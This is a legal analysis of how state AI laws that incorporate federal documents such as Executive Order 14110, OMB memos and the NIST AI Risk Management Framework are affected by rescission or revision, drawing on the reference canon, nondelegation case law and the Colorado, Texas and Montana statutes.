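# Fragility of AI Rules That Incorporate Federal Frameworks by Reference

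## Federal AI orders and frameworks, and what the 2025 rescission ended

A law incorporates an outside document by reference when it gives the document legal effect by naming it instead of writing out its content. A state legislature that wants companies to control the risks of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems could write its own standards, which takes time and expertise. Or it could pass one sentence telling companies to follow the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes state legislatures doing roughly this by pointing AI developers to the NIST framework or to ISO 42001, an international standard, which builds non-binding guidance into legal requirements.

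In this report, a referring rule is a state, local or company rule that cites a federal order, memo, standard or framework, and the source document is the federal document it cites. Federal officials control the source document and can rescind (formally withdraw), rewrite or rename it without consulting anyone who cites it. That risk became real on January 20, 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the main federal order on AI within hours of taking office.

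Two presidential orders show the difference between citing a definition and copying it. Executive Order (EO) 14110, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register, defines AI by citing 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a paragraph of the U.S. Code, and reproducing its definition in full. EO 14179, in the Federal Register (2025), cites the same paragraph without reproducing the definition. If Congress repealed the paragraph, the older order would still contain the definition, but the meaning of the newer order's citation would be open to dispute. The drawback of copying is that the copied definition would stay the same even if Congress improved the original.

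### Who can undo which federal document

Some federal AI documents are much harder to remove than others. In the table below, OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

| Instrument | AI example | Who can undo it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Congress | A bill through both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote to override a veto |
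| Regulation | Rules for cloud providers that EO 14110 ordered the Commerce Department to propose | The agency, for a final rule; Congress can also override it and a court can strike it down | Usually public notice, a comment period and published reasons |
| Executive order | EO 14110 | The sitting president | A signature on a new order |
| OMB memo | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | The OMB director, or the president by instruction | A new memo, though a statute may oblige OMB to have one |
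| Voluntary NIST framework | AI RMF | NIST | A new version; for the AI RMF, Congress requires collaboration with outside organizations |

The categories overlap because one document often rests on several others. A president can use an executive order to activate a power that Congress granted decades earlier, and that power remains in law if a successor revokes the order. An OMB memo can carry out both an order and a statute. Predicting how a revocation will affect a document requires identifying the legal authority behind it, which the title does not reliably show.

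### What Executive Order 14110 did

President Joe Biden signed EO 14110 on October 30, 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and much of it assigns agencies tasks with deadlines counted in days.

Section 4.2 placed the heaviest burden on AI companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have the Secretary of Commerce collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights,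 and the results of red-team tests, which attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write voluntary guidance for companies, including a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, a companion to its existing framework for secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. Section 4.3 began moving the AI RMF itself from voluntary to binding through incorporation by reference within the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security was to build the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps toward making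 all or part of them mandatory. Had Homeland Security finished the guidelines by its deadline, the 240 days would have ended in late December 2024, about four weeks before the revocation.

Section 10.1, on the government's own use of AI, gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance requiring a Chief AI Officer at each agency and minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden's drafters took some of those safeguards from the AI RMF and from the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

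OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10, on the 150th day after EO 14110 was signed. The memo created two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and required agencies to follow minimum practices for both. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, cited EO 14110 and two statutes as authority, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. M-24-10 covered independent regulatory agencies, which EO 14110 had left out, because the statutes defined "agency" more broadly. A second memo, M-24-18, set rules for buying AI. OMB finalized it in October 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*.

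### The undoing, January to April 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 with a single line, item (ggg) in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which is EO 14148. He later counted 78 rescinded orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). According to the Wiley alert, EO 14148 did not list EO 14141, Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure.

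The revocation's effect on work already done under the order was less clear. Section 3(b) of EO 14148 instructed two White House policy directors to review all actions taken under the listed orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. The section named no AI document, and its instruction left each action in place until someone acted on it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* holds that the repeal nullified the order but did not address agency actions taken under it. That is nearly right, except that Section 3(b) required this review.

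Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed EO 14179. Its opening section describes the order as revoking existing AI policies, but its operative sections revoke none and instead set up a second, more specific review. The White House advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security were to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under EO 14110 and identify those that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting ones, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where they could not finish at once, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. This provision reflects the fact that a president cannot cancel everything by signature, since some actions can only be undone through a separate procedure.

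EO 14179 singled out only two documents by number, M-24-10 and M-24-18, and gave OMB 60 days to revise them "as necessary" to fit the new policy. Both memos therefore remained OMB's guidance for 73 days after the revocation of the order that had prompted them.

On April 3, 2025, ten days past the deadline, OMB director Russell Vought replaced both memos. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) rescinded M-24-10, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) rescinded M-24-18. The administration presented the change as a break, and in its announcement (White House, 2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

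The policy changed less than the announcement suggests. M-25-21 keeps the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards at large agencies and the annual public inventories of AI uses. It merges the two Biden-era categories into one, "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems and write impact assessments before deployment, and must stop using a system that does not comply. Some passages carry over almost word for word, including a footnote on what should happen if a court blocks part of the memo. But the new list of duties for Chief AI Officers drops promoting equity and inclusion, and small-scale pilot projects can be exempted from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Anex-Ries, an outside analyst, told FedScoop that the core requirements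 survived "on paper" and that it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

Federal law required OMB to maintain part of this continuity. Vought's memo acknowledges in a footnote that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The Act is also the basis for a provision in both the Biden and Trump versions that requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. Unless Congress changed the law, even a president who rejected all of M-24-10 would still have needed some memo in its place.

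Replacing a memo can still leave gaps. M-25-22 rescinded the old purchasing memo in April 2025, but its own rules apply only to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days later, at the end of September, and to contract options exercised after that date. On a plain reading, neither memo's specific terms covered a contract that an agency advertised in June 2025, although general procurement law still applied. Anyone outside the federal government who had cited M-24-10 by number, or borrowed its term "rights-impacting AI", was now relying on a withdrawn document, even though much of the substance was available under a new number and label.

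### What ended, what OMB replaced and what NIST still publishes

The revocation ended the reporting duties for large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. These duties were vulnerable because they depended on a standing presidential instruction to the Commerce Department. If Commerce had already put them in a final regulation, it would ordinarily have needed a new rulemaking to repeal them. The plan to make AI RMF-based guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure also lost its basis, because the only instruction to pursue it was in the revoked order.

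The legal powers behind these duties remain, so a later president could reimpose similar ones without waiting for Congress. The Defense Production Act is still law. EO 14110 had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models. Biden based that instruction on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported the revocation of EO 14110 and added that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect".

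The two OMB memos are the clear cases of replacement. OMB withdrew them and issued new memos, one governing how agencies use AI and the other how they buy it.

Finished publications fared best, because revoking an order ends its instructions but does not withdraw documents that agencies have already published. Shortly after the revocation, Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, predicted in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them. That prediction has held for the Generative AI Profile, NIST's best-known work under the order.

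### Why the AI RMF stood, and how its companion survived

The AI RMF survived the rescission of EO 14110 because it never depended on the order. NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. Congress had directed NIST to develop, "and periodically update", a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in a provision that is now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The law also requires the framework to offer standards and practices for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, and to set common definitions for properties such as transparency, safety, privacy, fairness and bias. The framework may not require anyone to use a particular product.

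The framework NIST wrote to meet this mandate has two parts, which NIST summarizes on its AI resource site. Part 1 covers how organizations can think about AI risk and lists seven traits of a trustworthy system. The system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It is safe, and it is secure and resilient enough to withstand attacks and failures. It is accountable and transparent, so people can find out about it and know who answers for it, and its workings and outputs are explainable and interpretable. It also protects privacy and is fair, which for NIST includes keeping harmful bias in check. Part 2, the Core, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the organization's policies and lines of responsibility, and applies at every stage. Map means working out what a particular system is for, where people will use it and what could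 go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking those risks. Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first and then dealing with them. NIST breaks each function into categories and subcategories, but it wrote the framework as flexible guidance for organizations of any size, and the framework sets no threshold for compliance. A legislature that requires organizations to follow it therefore has to define compliance itself.

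Even federal agencies have no general duty to use the AI RMF. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to create one, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The 2020 Act protects the AI RMF's existence better than its wording. NIST would defy Congress if it abolished the framework without replacing it, but Congress also told NIST to revise it periodically, as NIST is now doing at the White House's direction. Rules that name the AI RMF therefore can't rely on the Act to preserve any given sentence of it.

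The Generative AI Profile has a weaker legal basis, because it is the companion document that section 4.1 of EO 14110 required. A NIST profile adapts the general framework to a particular technology or sector, and this one, NIST AI 600-1, proposes actions for risks that generative AI creates or worsens. NIST released it on July 26, 2024, the last of the 270 days allowed, as one of four publications that day in support of the order, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page archived by the ACLU of Massachusetts.

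NIST has since removed some of its references to Biden's order. In January 2025, its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), still introduced the Profile as "Developed in part to fulfill" the order. By mid-2026, NIST had removed that clause from the page, though the Profile itself was still available. It had also cut its page about the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, to one sentence recording the rescission. The Profile's formal record, the catalog entry for Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, still describes the work as written "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order (EO) 14110", and NIST last updated that entry in April 2026.

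The Profile most likely survived because it no longer depended on the order once NIST had finished writing it. It imposes no duty that could lapse, and the 2020 Act separately gives NIST a general mission to advance AI guidelines, so the agency had authority to publish it with or without Biden's instruction. The review under EO 14179 could have led to its withdrawal but had not as of mid-2026. However, Congress required only the framework, not a generative AI companion to it. NIST could therefore withdraw the Profile without breaching any specific command in the 2020 Act, and a state rule that names AI 600-1 relies on a document with less support in federal law than the AI RMF.

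## How courts treat a reference whose source is amended or repealed

When a federal agency withdraws a document, the wording of state laws that cite it stays the same, but their effect depends on how a court reads the citation. On a static reading, the legislature adopted the document as it stood on a fixed date, usually the day it passed the referring law, so later changes, including withdrawal, have no effect. On a dynamic reading, the legislature adopted the document as it changes over time, so withdrawal can remove all the duties the law took from it.

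Judges first check whether the legislature fixed a date or wrote "as amended". If it did neither, they ask whether it cited a particular provision or a whole body of law, because the usual presumption differs between the two. They also check whether a state interpretation statute replaces that presumption. If they conclude that the reference includes later federal amendments, a constitutional problem arises, because a state legislature may not be free to let federal officials rewrite state law.

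### Express words about timing

A phrase such as "as in effect on July 1, 2024" makes a reference static, and "as amended from time to time" makes it dynamic. Section 25018 of California's Corporations Code uses a dynamic reference, defining five federal securities laws as the acts of those names "as amended before or after the effective date of this law". Cal Corporate Law's *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* points out that Congress repealed one of the five, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, in 2005. California's drafters had planned for amendment but not for repeal, and it is far from clear that "as amended" covers repeal.

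Other legislatures have planned for repeal. An old federal law on foreign ownership of land, quoted in the California Supreme Court's *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres, Inc.* (1948), preserved rights under existing treaties "so long as such treaties are in force, and no longer". New Mexico's Prohibition-era statute, reproduced on the legal database NMOneSource, outlawed everything that the National Prohibition Act outlawed and included a clause on what would happen "whenever Congress shall amend or repeal" that act. When a statute includes such a clause, a court has little left to interpret.

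### The reference canon from 1838 to 2024

If a law does not specify which version of its source applies, courts turn to a rule of interpretation called the reference canon. The U.S. Supreme Court restated it in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a case about the immunity of international organizations from lawsuits. Under the canon, a reference to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands when a question arises. A reference to another statute by title or section number adopts that statute's text as it stood on the day the legislature passed the referring law. *Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett, 2025) shows that courts did not always make this distinction.

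In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court treated a reference as static even though it named no statute. In February 1801, Congress had greatly widened the powers of the federal circuit courts. Later that month, it created a circuit court for the District of Columbia and gave it the powers that the law vested in the other circuit courts. In 1802, Congress repealed the wider powers but left the District's court in place. The Supreme Court held that the District's court kept the powers of February 1801, as though Congress had written them out in full. "No other rule would furnish any certainty as to what was the law," the majority reasoned. Chief Justice Taney dissented, arguing that Congress plainly meant the District's court to match the others, so its powers should change with theirs.

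The first edition of J. G. Sutherland's treatise on interpreting statutes, published in 1891, made the majority's approach a general rule. Every reference was static unless the legislature expressly showed otherwise, and repeal of the cited statute made no difference. The second edition, in 1904, kept that rule for references to particular provisions but read a reference to "the law generally which governs a particular subject" as including later changes to that law. By that test, the reference in *Kendall* looks general, and Taney would have had the better argument.

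In *Palermo*, a company's right to lease a theater depended on the choice. California's Alien Land Act barred Japanese nationals, and companies they owned, from holding land except to the extent allowed by "any treaty now existing" between the United States and Japan. A 1911 treaty allowed commercial leases. A company owned almost entirely by Japanese nationals leased a theater in Stockton, with an option to renew for ten years. The treaty ended on January 26, 1940, and 19 days later the company gave notice that it was renewing. In 1944 the building's new owner demanded that the company leave, arguing that its right to lease had ended with the treaty.

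The California Supreme Court held that the lease was valid because California had made the treaty's terms part of its own law, and they remained so after the treaty ended. The judges conceded that "any treaty now existing" allowed either reading. They chose the static one because they had "grave doubt" that a legislature could constitutionally give federal treaty-makers direct control over future state law, a question they did not have to decide. The opinion also noted that when Congress repealed the Volstead Act, which had enforced Prohibition, the general view was that state laws adopting or copying it did not automatically end. California courts kept using the same test. A 1989 appeals court decision, reproduced on a vendor page from the legal research company Alexi, quotes it.

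In *Union Cemetery v. Milwaukee* (1961), the Wisconsin Supreme Court explained how to tell the two kinds of reference apart. A specific reference names a statute by title or section number and adopts only part of the law on a subject, while a general reference adopts all of it. In the 1860s, Wisconsin exempted a Milwaukee cemetery from special assessments (charges for local improvements) by citing section 15 of a chapter on cemeteries. The legislature repealed that chapter in 1878. Because the citation was specific, the court held that the cemetery still had its exemption 83 years later. Three justices dissented, but only because they thought a later statute had ended the exemption.

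Both courts added that if the law cited by a general reference is repealed, the reference no longer incorporates anything. That is the most dangerous outcome for a rule that depends on a federal document, but the authority for it is weaker than the courts' confident wording suggests. The *Palermo* court assumed the point and admitted that it knew of no such case. The *Union Cemetery* court stated it as settled and cited two earlier Wisconsin decisions, but did not need to apply it because the reference in that case was specific.

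*Brown v. United States* (2024) cast further doubt on the canon. Federal law sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for people who illegally possess a gun after three serious convictions. These include convictions for state drug crimes that involve a controlled substance "as defined in section 102 of the Controlled Substances Act". That definition depends on lists that the Attorney General updates every year. The government wanted to use the list from the time of the state drug crime, while one defendant wanted the list from the time of the gun crime and another wanted the list from sentencing. The Supreme Court sided with the government, 6 to 3. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, found it hard to see the citation as anything but specific. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it was general in effect because nobody can apply the definition without the lists.

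Under the canon, a specific reference in *Brown* would have meant the list from 1986, when Congress wrote the citation. Hartnett observes that nobody in the case applied the canon that way. The majority called the reference specific but used a later list. Lower courts have also avoided the canon by relabeling specific references as general. In 1977 a federal appeals court decided that a citation to a numbered section was "a general reference masquerading as a specific and descriptive reference". A state lawyer who relies on the canon to defend an AI rule can expect the label "specific" to help a great deal, but not to guarantee the result.

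### Whether all references should be dynamic

Hartnett would drop the distinction and presume that every reference to the U.S. Code or the federal court rules includes later amendments. Much of the argument is historical. Before 1875 there was no official code of federal law, only volumes of acts in the order Congress passed them. A judge in 1840 who found that an 1832 law cited an 1815 law could read the two together, but tracking every amendment in between was far harder. Readers today look up the current code, which already includes the amendments, and naturally take a citation to mean the current text.

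Hartnett says legislative drafters cite another law either to save the trouble of copying it or to keep the two laws working together. Copying now takes a few mouse clicks, so the second reason is usually the real one, and it calls for a dynamic reading. A drafter who wants frozen text can say so in a few words. Hartnett also points to an earlier failure of static reading. A 1789 statute told federal courts to use the procedure of the state they sat in, and judges read it as static. By 1848, federal courts in New York were supposed to follow the state's procedure of 1789 while the state's own courts used a modern code.

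Hartnett proposes that when a cited provision is repealed, courts should use the last version in force before the repeal, because legislators often repeal a section without noticing that another law cites it. If the legislature has merely renumbered the section, the court should apply it under its new number. Under this proposal, a dynamic reference picks up every amendment but still has content after a repeal, which makes it much less risky than the kind of general reference the Wisconsin court described.

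The older rule still has much in its favor. A static reference gives effect to the text that legislators could read before voting, and it lets people learn what the law is without tracing later changes to another document. Hartnett accepts that the older rule may still make sense where the cited law is not in a code, or where a state constitution limits how legislatures amend statutes. New Jersey's constitution goes further and forbids an act from incorporating "any existing law" without inserting its text.

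A bigger difficulty for AI rules is that Hartnett's argument concerns federal statutes that cite other federal statutes, where Congress is responsible for both. When a state statute cites a federal document, the people who change the document answer to different voters and may not know the statute exists.

### State interpretation statutes

Some states have set their own default rule by statute. The Arizona Legislature's *Adopting statute by reference; subsequent amendments*, section 1-255 of the state code, provides that a reference to a statute "applies to all reenactments, revisions or amendments" of it. Citing an Arizona statute by section number therefore does not freeze its text. But the provision covers only references to "a statute" and does not mention repeal. An Arizona law that cited an executive order or a NIST framework would fall outside its wording, and a judge would apply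 the reference canon instead.

Oregon takes a more careful approach. Section 174.060, *Effect of amendment of statute adopted by reference*, extends both specific and general references to later amendments and to statutes that expressly replace the original, except where the new text is "substantially different in the nature of its essential provisions" from the old. A reference therefore includes ordinary updates but not a change of purpose, which is roughly what a state would want when it borrows from federal AI policy that can reverse after an election.

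According to an annotation to the Oregon statute, however, the Oregon Court of Appeals held in *State v. Charlesworth/Parks* (1997) that the section does not apply to statutes that refer to non-Oregon law. For a federal source, Oregon judges would presumably rely on the distinction between specific and general references. A 1966 Oregon Attorney General opinion quotes that distinction from a 1959 Oregon case, in wording almost identical to *Palermo*. The opinion considered whether a statute that mentioned congressional districts meant the old boundaries or the new ones.

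### The constitutional limit on adopting future federal rules

A dynamic reference can also be unconstitutional. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to another body. Federal courts require only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. Silver (2022), in *Nondelegation in the States*, describes how state courts apply the doctrine in many more settings. Postell and May (2023), in *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines*, list incorporation by reference among the doctrine's targeted applications, alongside delegation to private parties and delegation of the power to tax.

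Lawyers in California trace the limit on adopting future federal rules to *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), a dispute over citrus fruit. In 1935 the state passed a farm law to match federal controls on fruit shipped across state lines with similar controls on fruit sold within California. Section 5 applied every federal order on the subject, "heretofore or hereafter made", to sales within the state, and a group of shippers challenged it. Justice Langdon wrote for the California Supreme Court that a state may adopt existing federal rules, but that adopting future ones "is generally held to be an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power".

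That famous sentence did not decide the case. The court declined to rule on section 5 because nobody had enforced a federal order under it. The state's director of agriculture had used a different section, which required the director to hold a hearing, find that the federal controls served the purposes of the California law, and issue a separate state license. The court upheld this procedure because the director, not a federal official, made the rule. The shippers also argued that the state law had lost its basis when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of the federal farm act in 1936. But the California law was to last "while there exists any federal regulation of any agricultural business", and some such regulation still existed.

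A later California court applied the sentence as a firm rule. In *People v. Kruger* (1975), it overturned a conviction for exceeding the catch limit on yellowfin tuna, partly because the state regulation had adopted federal limits "as such regulations may be revised or amended in the future". According to the opinion, as quoted in Cal Corporate Law, no California court had ever approved such a reference. The legislature has kept writing them, as section 25018 of the Corporations Code shows. Such a reference can stay in the law for decades if nobody has a reason to challenge it.

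The ban on adopting future federal law is less uniform across the states than some judges have described it. *Brock* itself relied on decisions from New York and Kentucky that upheld retaliatory taxes. Under such a tax, a state charges an out-of-state insurer whatever the insurer's home state charges outsiders. The home state's future decisions set the rate, but the courts accepted this because the taxing state had chosen the policy in advance and used the other state's law only as a trigger. The line between a trigger and a delegation is hard to draw, so a legislature that wants to use a federal AI standard would do well to write its own policy into the statute first.

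The Arizona Supreme Court's *Clinton Roberts, et al. v. State of Arizona* (2022) is the most forceful recent decision on borrowed federal law. Prison officers sued for overtime for the roughly 30 minutes they spent in security lines before each shift. The state replied that Arizona had adopted the Portal-to-Portal Act, a 1947 federal law that lets employers not pay for some activities before the main work begins. It cited a state statute that granted overtime "if by the person's job classification overtime compensation is mandated by federal law" and a state agency's rule that incorporated two parts of the federal wage regulations.

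The court rejected both arguments without dissent. The statute borrowed only the federal rules on which jobs qualify for overtime, and judges should presume that state law governs "unless we find a manifest intent to adopt federal law". The agency's rule did not change the result because the legislature had never clearly authorized the agency to make that choice. The justices added that the legislature probably could not have delegated such a major policy decision anyway. They sent the case back to the trial court to decide under state law whether time in the security lines counts as work.

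*Roberts* did not settle whether dynamic references are constitutional. The agency had adopted the federal regulations as they stood in July 2012, so its reference was static, and the court repeated that a legislature may adopt existing federal law. The state's argument failed because of the scope of what the legislature had authorized, and the case involved no change in the federal source. Still, according to the Arizona State Law Journal, the decision set a stricter standard for delegation, and an agency that adopts a NIST framework under a vague grant of power should take it as a warning.

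Before the ruling, *Arizona agencies should not transfer the state's legislative power to D.C.* (Dynar, 2022) urged the court to end incorporation by Arizona agencies altogether. Dynar's law firm, the Pacific Legal Foundation, had counted more than 200 examples, in fields from health care to transportation. The firm objects that voters elect neither the state officials who adopt the federal text nor the federal officials who write it.

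Defenders of dynamic references reply that banning them in advance is the wrong remedy. A state agency can decide whether to adopt each new federal version and answer to the governor and legislature for its decision. Courts can then strike down arbitrary adoptions. *Brock* supports this reply because the director of agriculture played that role, though under *Roberts* the legislature must grant the power clearly. This arrangement seems the best way to keep a borrowed AI standard both current and under state control. But it requires staff who understand the subject, and states often cite federal documents because they lack such staff.

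The loss of control is less serious when a state can easily reverse it. Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, accepts that dynamic references save lawmakers work and can produce better rules, but argues that the harm to democracy grows as the reference becomes harder to revoke. A reference in a state statute is relatively easy to revoke because the legislature can repeal it at the next session, but this helps only if legislators notice the federal change. Boyd (2008), in *Looking Glass Law*, argues that courts and legislatures have paid too little attention to a practice that began as a way to save space and now lets one government adopt another's future laws.

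A static reference is constitutionally safe and survives a federal rescission, but its text goes out of date. In 1925, the Illinois Supreme Court gave the word "electors" in an 1887 law on jury lists its 1887 meaning, which kept women off the lists even though they had won voting rights in Illinois in 1913. A dynamic reference avoids that kind of result, but it adopts federal reversals as well as improvements, and it may be void in some states. Judges who want to avoid the constitutional question will tend to read an unclear reference as static, as the *Palermo* court did.

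### Executive orders and voluntary guidance

Courts developed these rules for statutes, and how they apply to executive orders and voluntary guidance is less settled. The static rule in *Palermo* covers any "statute, regulation, or ordinance", and the court extended it to a treaty because treaties have the force of federal statutes. *Brown* involved lists that the Attorney General updates. But none of the leading cases, from *Kendall* to *Roberts*, involved a reference to an executive order or a voluntary framework, so a court deciding an AI case would have to reason by analogy.

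The analogy is fairly easy to draw for a static reading. If citing a text has the same effect as copying it, the legal status of the original hardly matters. A legislature can enact any definition, including one from a revoked order, and a president cannot repeal a state statute by revoking the document it cites. The weak point is that the *Palermo* court relied on the treaty's legal force, and the AI RMF has none. Hartnett's case for dynamic readings is also much weaker here, because executive orders appear in the Federal Register in order of publication, much as acts of Congress did before there was a code.

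A dynamic reading is harder to defend. NIST does not make law when it revises a voluntary guide, and it need not follow the procedure that federal agencies use for regulations, but a dynamic reference would turn the revision into binding state law. Judges who already doubt that Congress may write future state law would have more reason to doubt that NIST may, since no one in the federal government would have voted for the new text as law.

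### An example: section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110

Suppose that in May 2024 a state required anyone who trains a "dual-use foundation model" to send safety test results to the state attorney general, with a fine for each missed report. The legislature defined that term by citing section 3(k) of EO 14110. In March 2025, after the order was revoked, a company finishes training a model that fits the definition. Whether the company has to report depends on how the legislature worded the citation.

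| Wording in the state law | Likely reading | Definition after January 20, 2025 | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, as in effect on October 30, 2023" | Static by its own terms | The 2023 text | Yes |
| "section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110" | Specific, so static | The 2023 text | Very likely |
| "section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, as amended" | Dynamic | In dispute | Uncertain |
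| "as defined in federal law" | General, so dynamic | Any other federal definition, or none | Only if a court finds another definition that covers the model |
| "section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, while that order is in force" | Ends with the order | None | No |

With the bare citation, the company's best argument is that the canon was made for statutes and that a court should not fine anyone under a revoked definition. The state has a good answer, because a reference to a numbered order and a lettered paragraph is about as specific as possible, and the company can still read the text in the Federal Register. Arizona's and Oregon's interpretation statutes would not change the result, since an executive order is not a "statute" and is not Oregon law.

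A court could read the words "as amended" in three ways. It could treat the revocation as the final amendment, so that the term no longer covers any model and the company doesn't have to report. It could apply Hartnett's rule for repealed provisions and use the last text in force, which is the 2023 text, because Biden never changed section 3(k). Or it could follow the reasoning in *Brock* and *Palermo*, decide that the legislature had no power to adopt a president's future definitions, and read the reference as static to save the law. The company would then still have to report, even though the court had accepted its constitutional argument. That argument would free the company from reporting only if the court struck down the whole requirement.

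Now suppose Trump had kept the order but raised the minimum in section 3(k) from tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. If the company's model had 70 billion, a dynamic reference would end the company's duty to report to the state without any vote in the state legislature. A static reference would keep both the duty and the old minimum, so a developer that later built a model with the same dangerous abilities but only 8 billion parameters would not have to report it. To cover that model, the legislature would have to write the definition it had avoided writing in 2024.

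## State laws that point to the NIST framework

Colorado, Texas and Montana have each passed an AI law that refers to a NIST document. The first was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), better known as the Colorado AI Act, which used the reference both to define a duty and to offer companies a defense. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the code chapter that contains the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, uses it only as part of a defense. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires companies only to consider the NIST framework.

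| Provision | Operative words | Version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, duty | Policy must be "reasonable considering" the AI RMF | "Latest version", so dynamic | ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework, or one the attorney general designates |
| Colorado, defense | Company is "otherwise in compliance with" the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | "Latest version", so dynamic | Another recognized framework, or one the attorney general designates |
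| Colorado, meaning of red teaming | The term as "defined or used by" NIST | Silent | None |
| Texas, defense | Defendant "substantially complies with" the Generative AI Profile | "Most recent version", so dynamic | Another recognized framework |
| Montana, duty to consider | Policy "considers guidance and standards in" the AI RMF | "Latest version", so dynamic | An ISO standard, another recognized framework, or a plan prepared under federal requirements |

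All three legislatures used dynamic wording for the NIST document but also named alternatives, so none of the main provisions depends on NIST alone.

### Colorado's duty and defense

The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers, who build these systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability.

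The duty tied to NIST fell on deployers, who had to adopt a risk management policy and program. Under the enacted text, the program had to be reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO 42001 or another recognized framework, as well as the deployer's size, the kind of systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. A deployer could therefore depart from parts of the AI RMF and still comply. Fryc describes the duty more strictly, as a requirement to align the program with one of these frameworks. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program requirement if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions.

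If NIST had withdrawn the AI RMF, deployers would still have needed a program. The act specified the program's purpose and required deployers to review it regularly. ISO/IEC 42001 would still have been available as a benchmark, and the attorney general could have designated another framework without waiting for the legislature.

It is unclear whether a weakened AI RMF would still have counted under Colorado's act. The act accepted "another" recognized framework only if its standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's own requirements. In the duty, that condition comes at the end of a list that begins with the AI RMF, so a court could apply it to the whole list or only to the last item. A weakened AI RMF would have dropped out of Colorado law automatically under the first reading but still counted under the second. The defense puts the condition in a separate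 paragraph that covers only the alternatives, but this doesn't settle how to read the duty. The drafters may have intended the same result in both places, or they may have worded the duty differently on purpose.

To use the defense in a suit by the attorney general, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it was otherwise in compliance with a framework. The defense joined the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", where the duty used "or". A company that followed only the AI RMF could therefore have met the duty but would have needed another basis for the defense.

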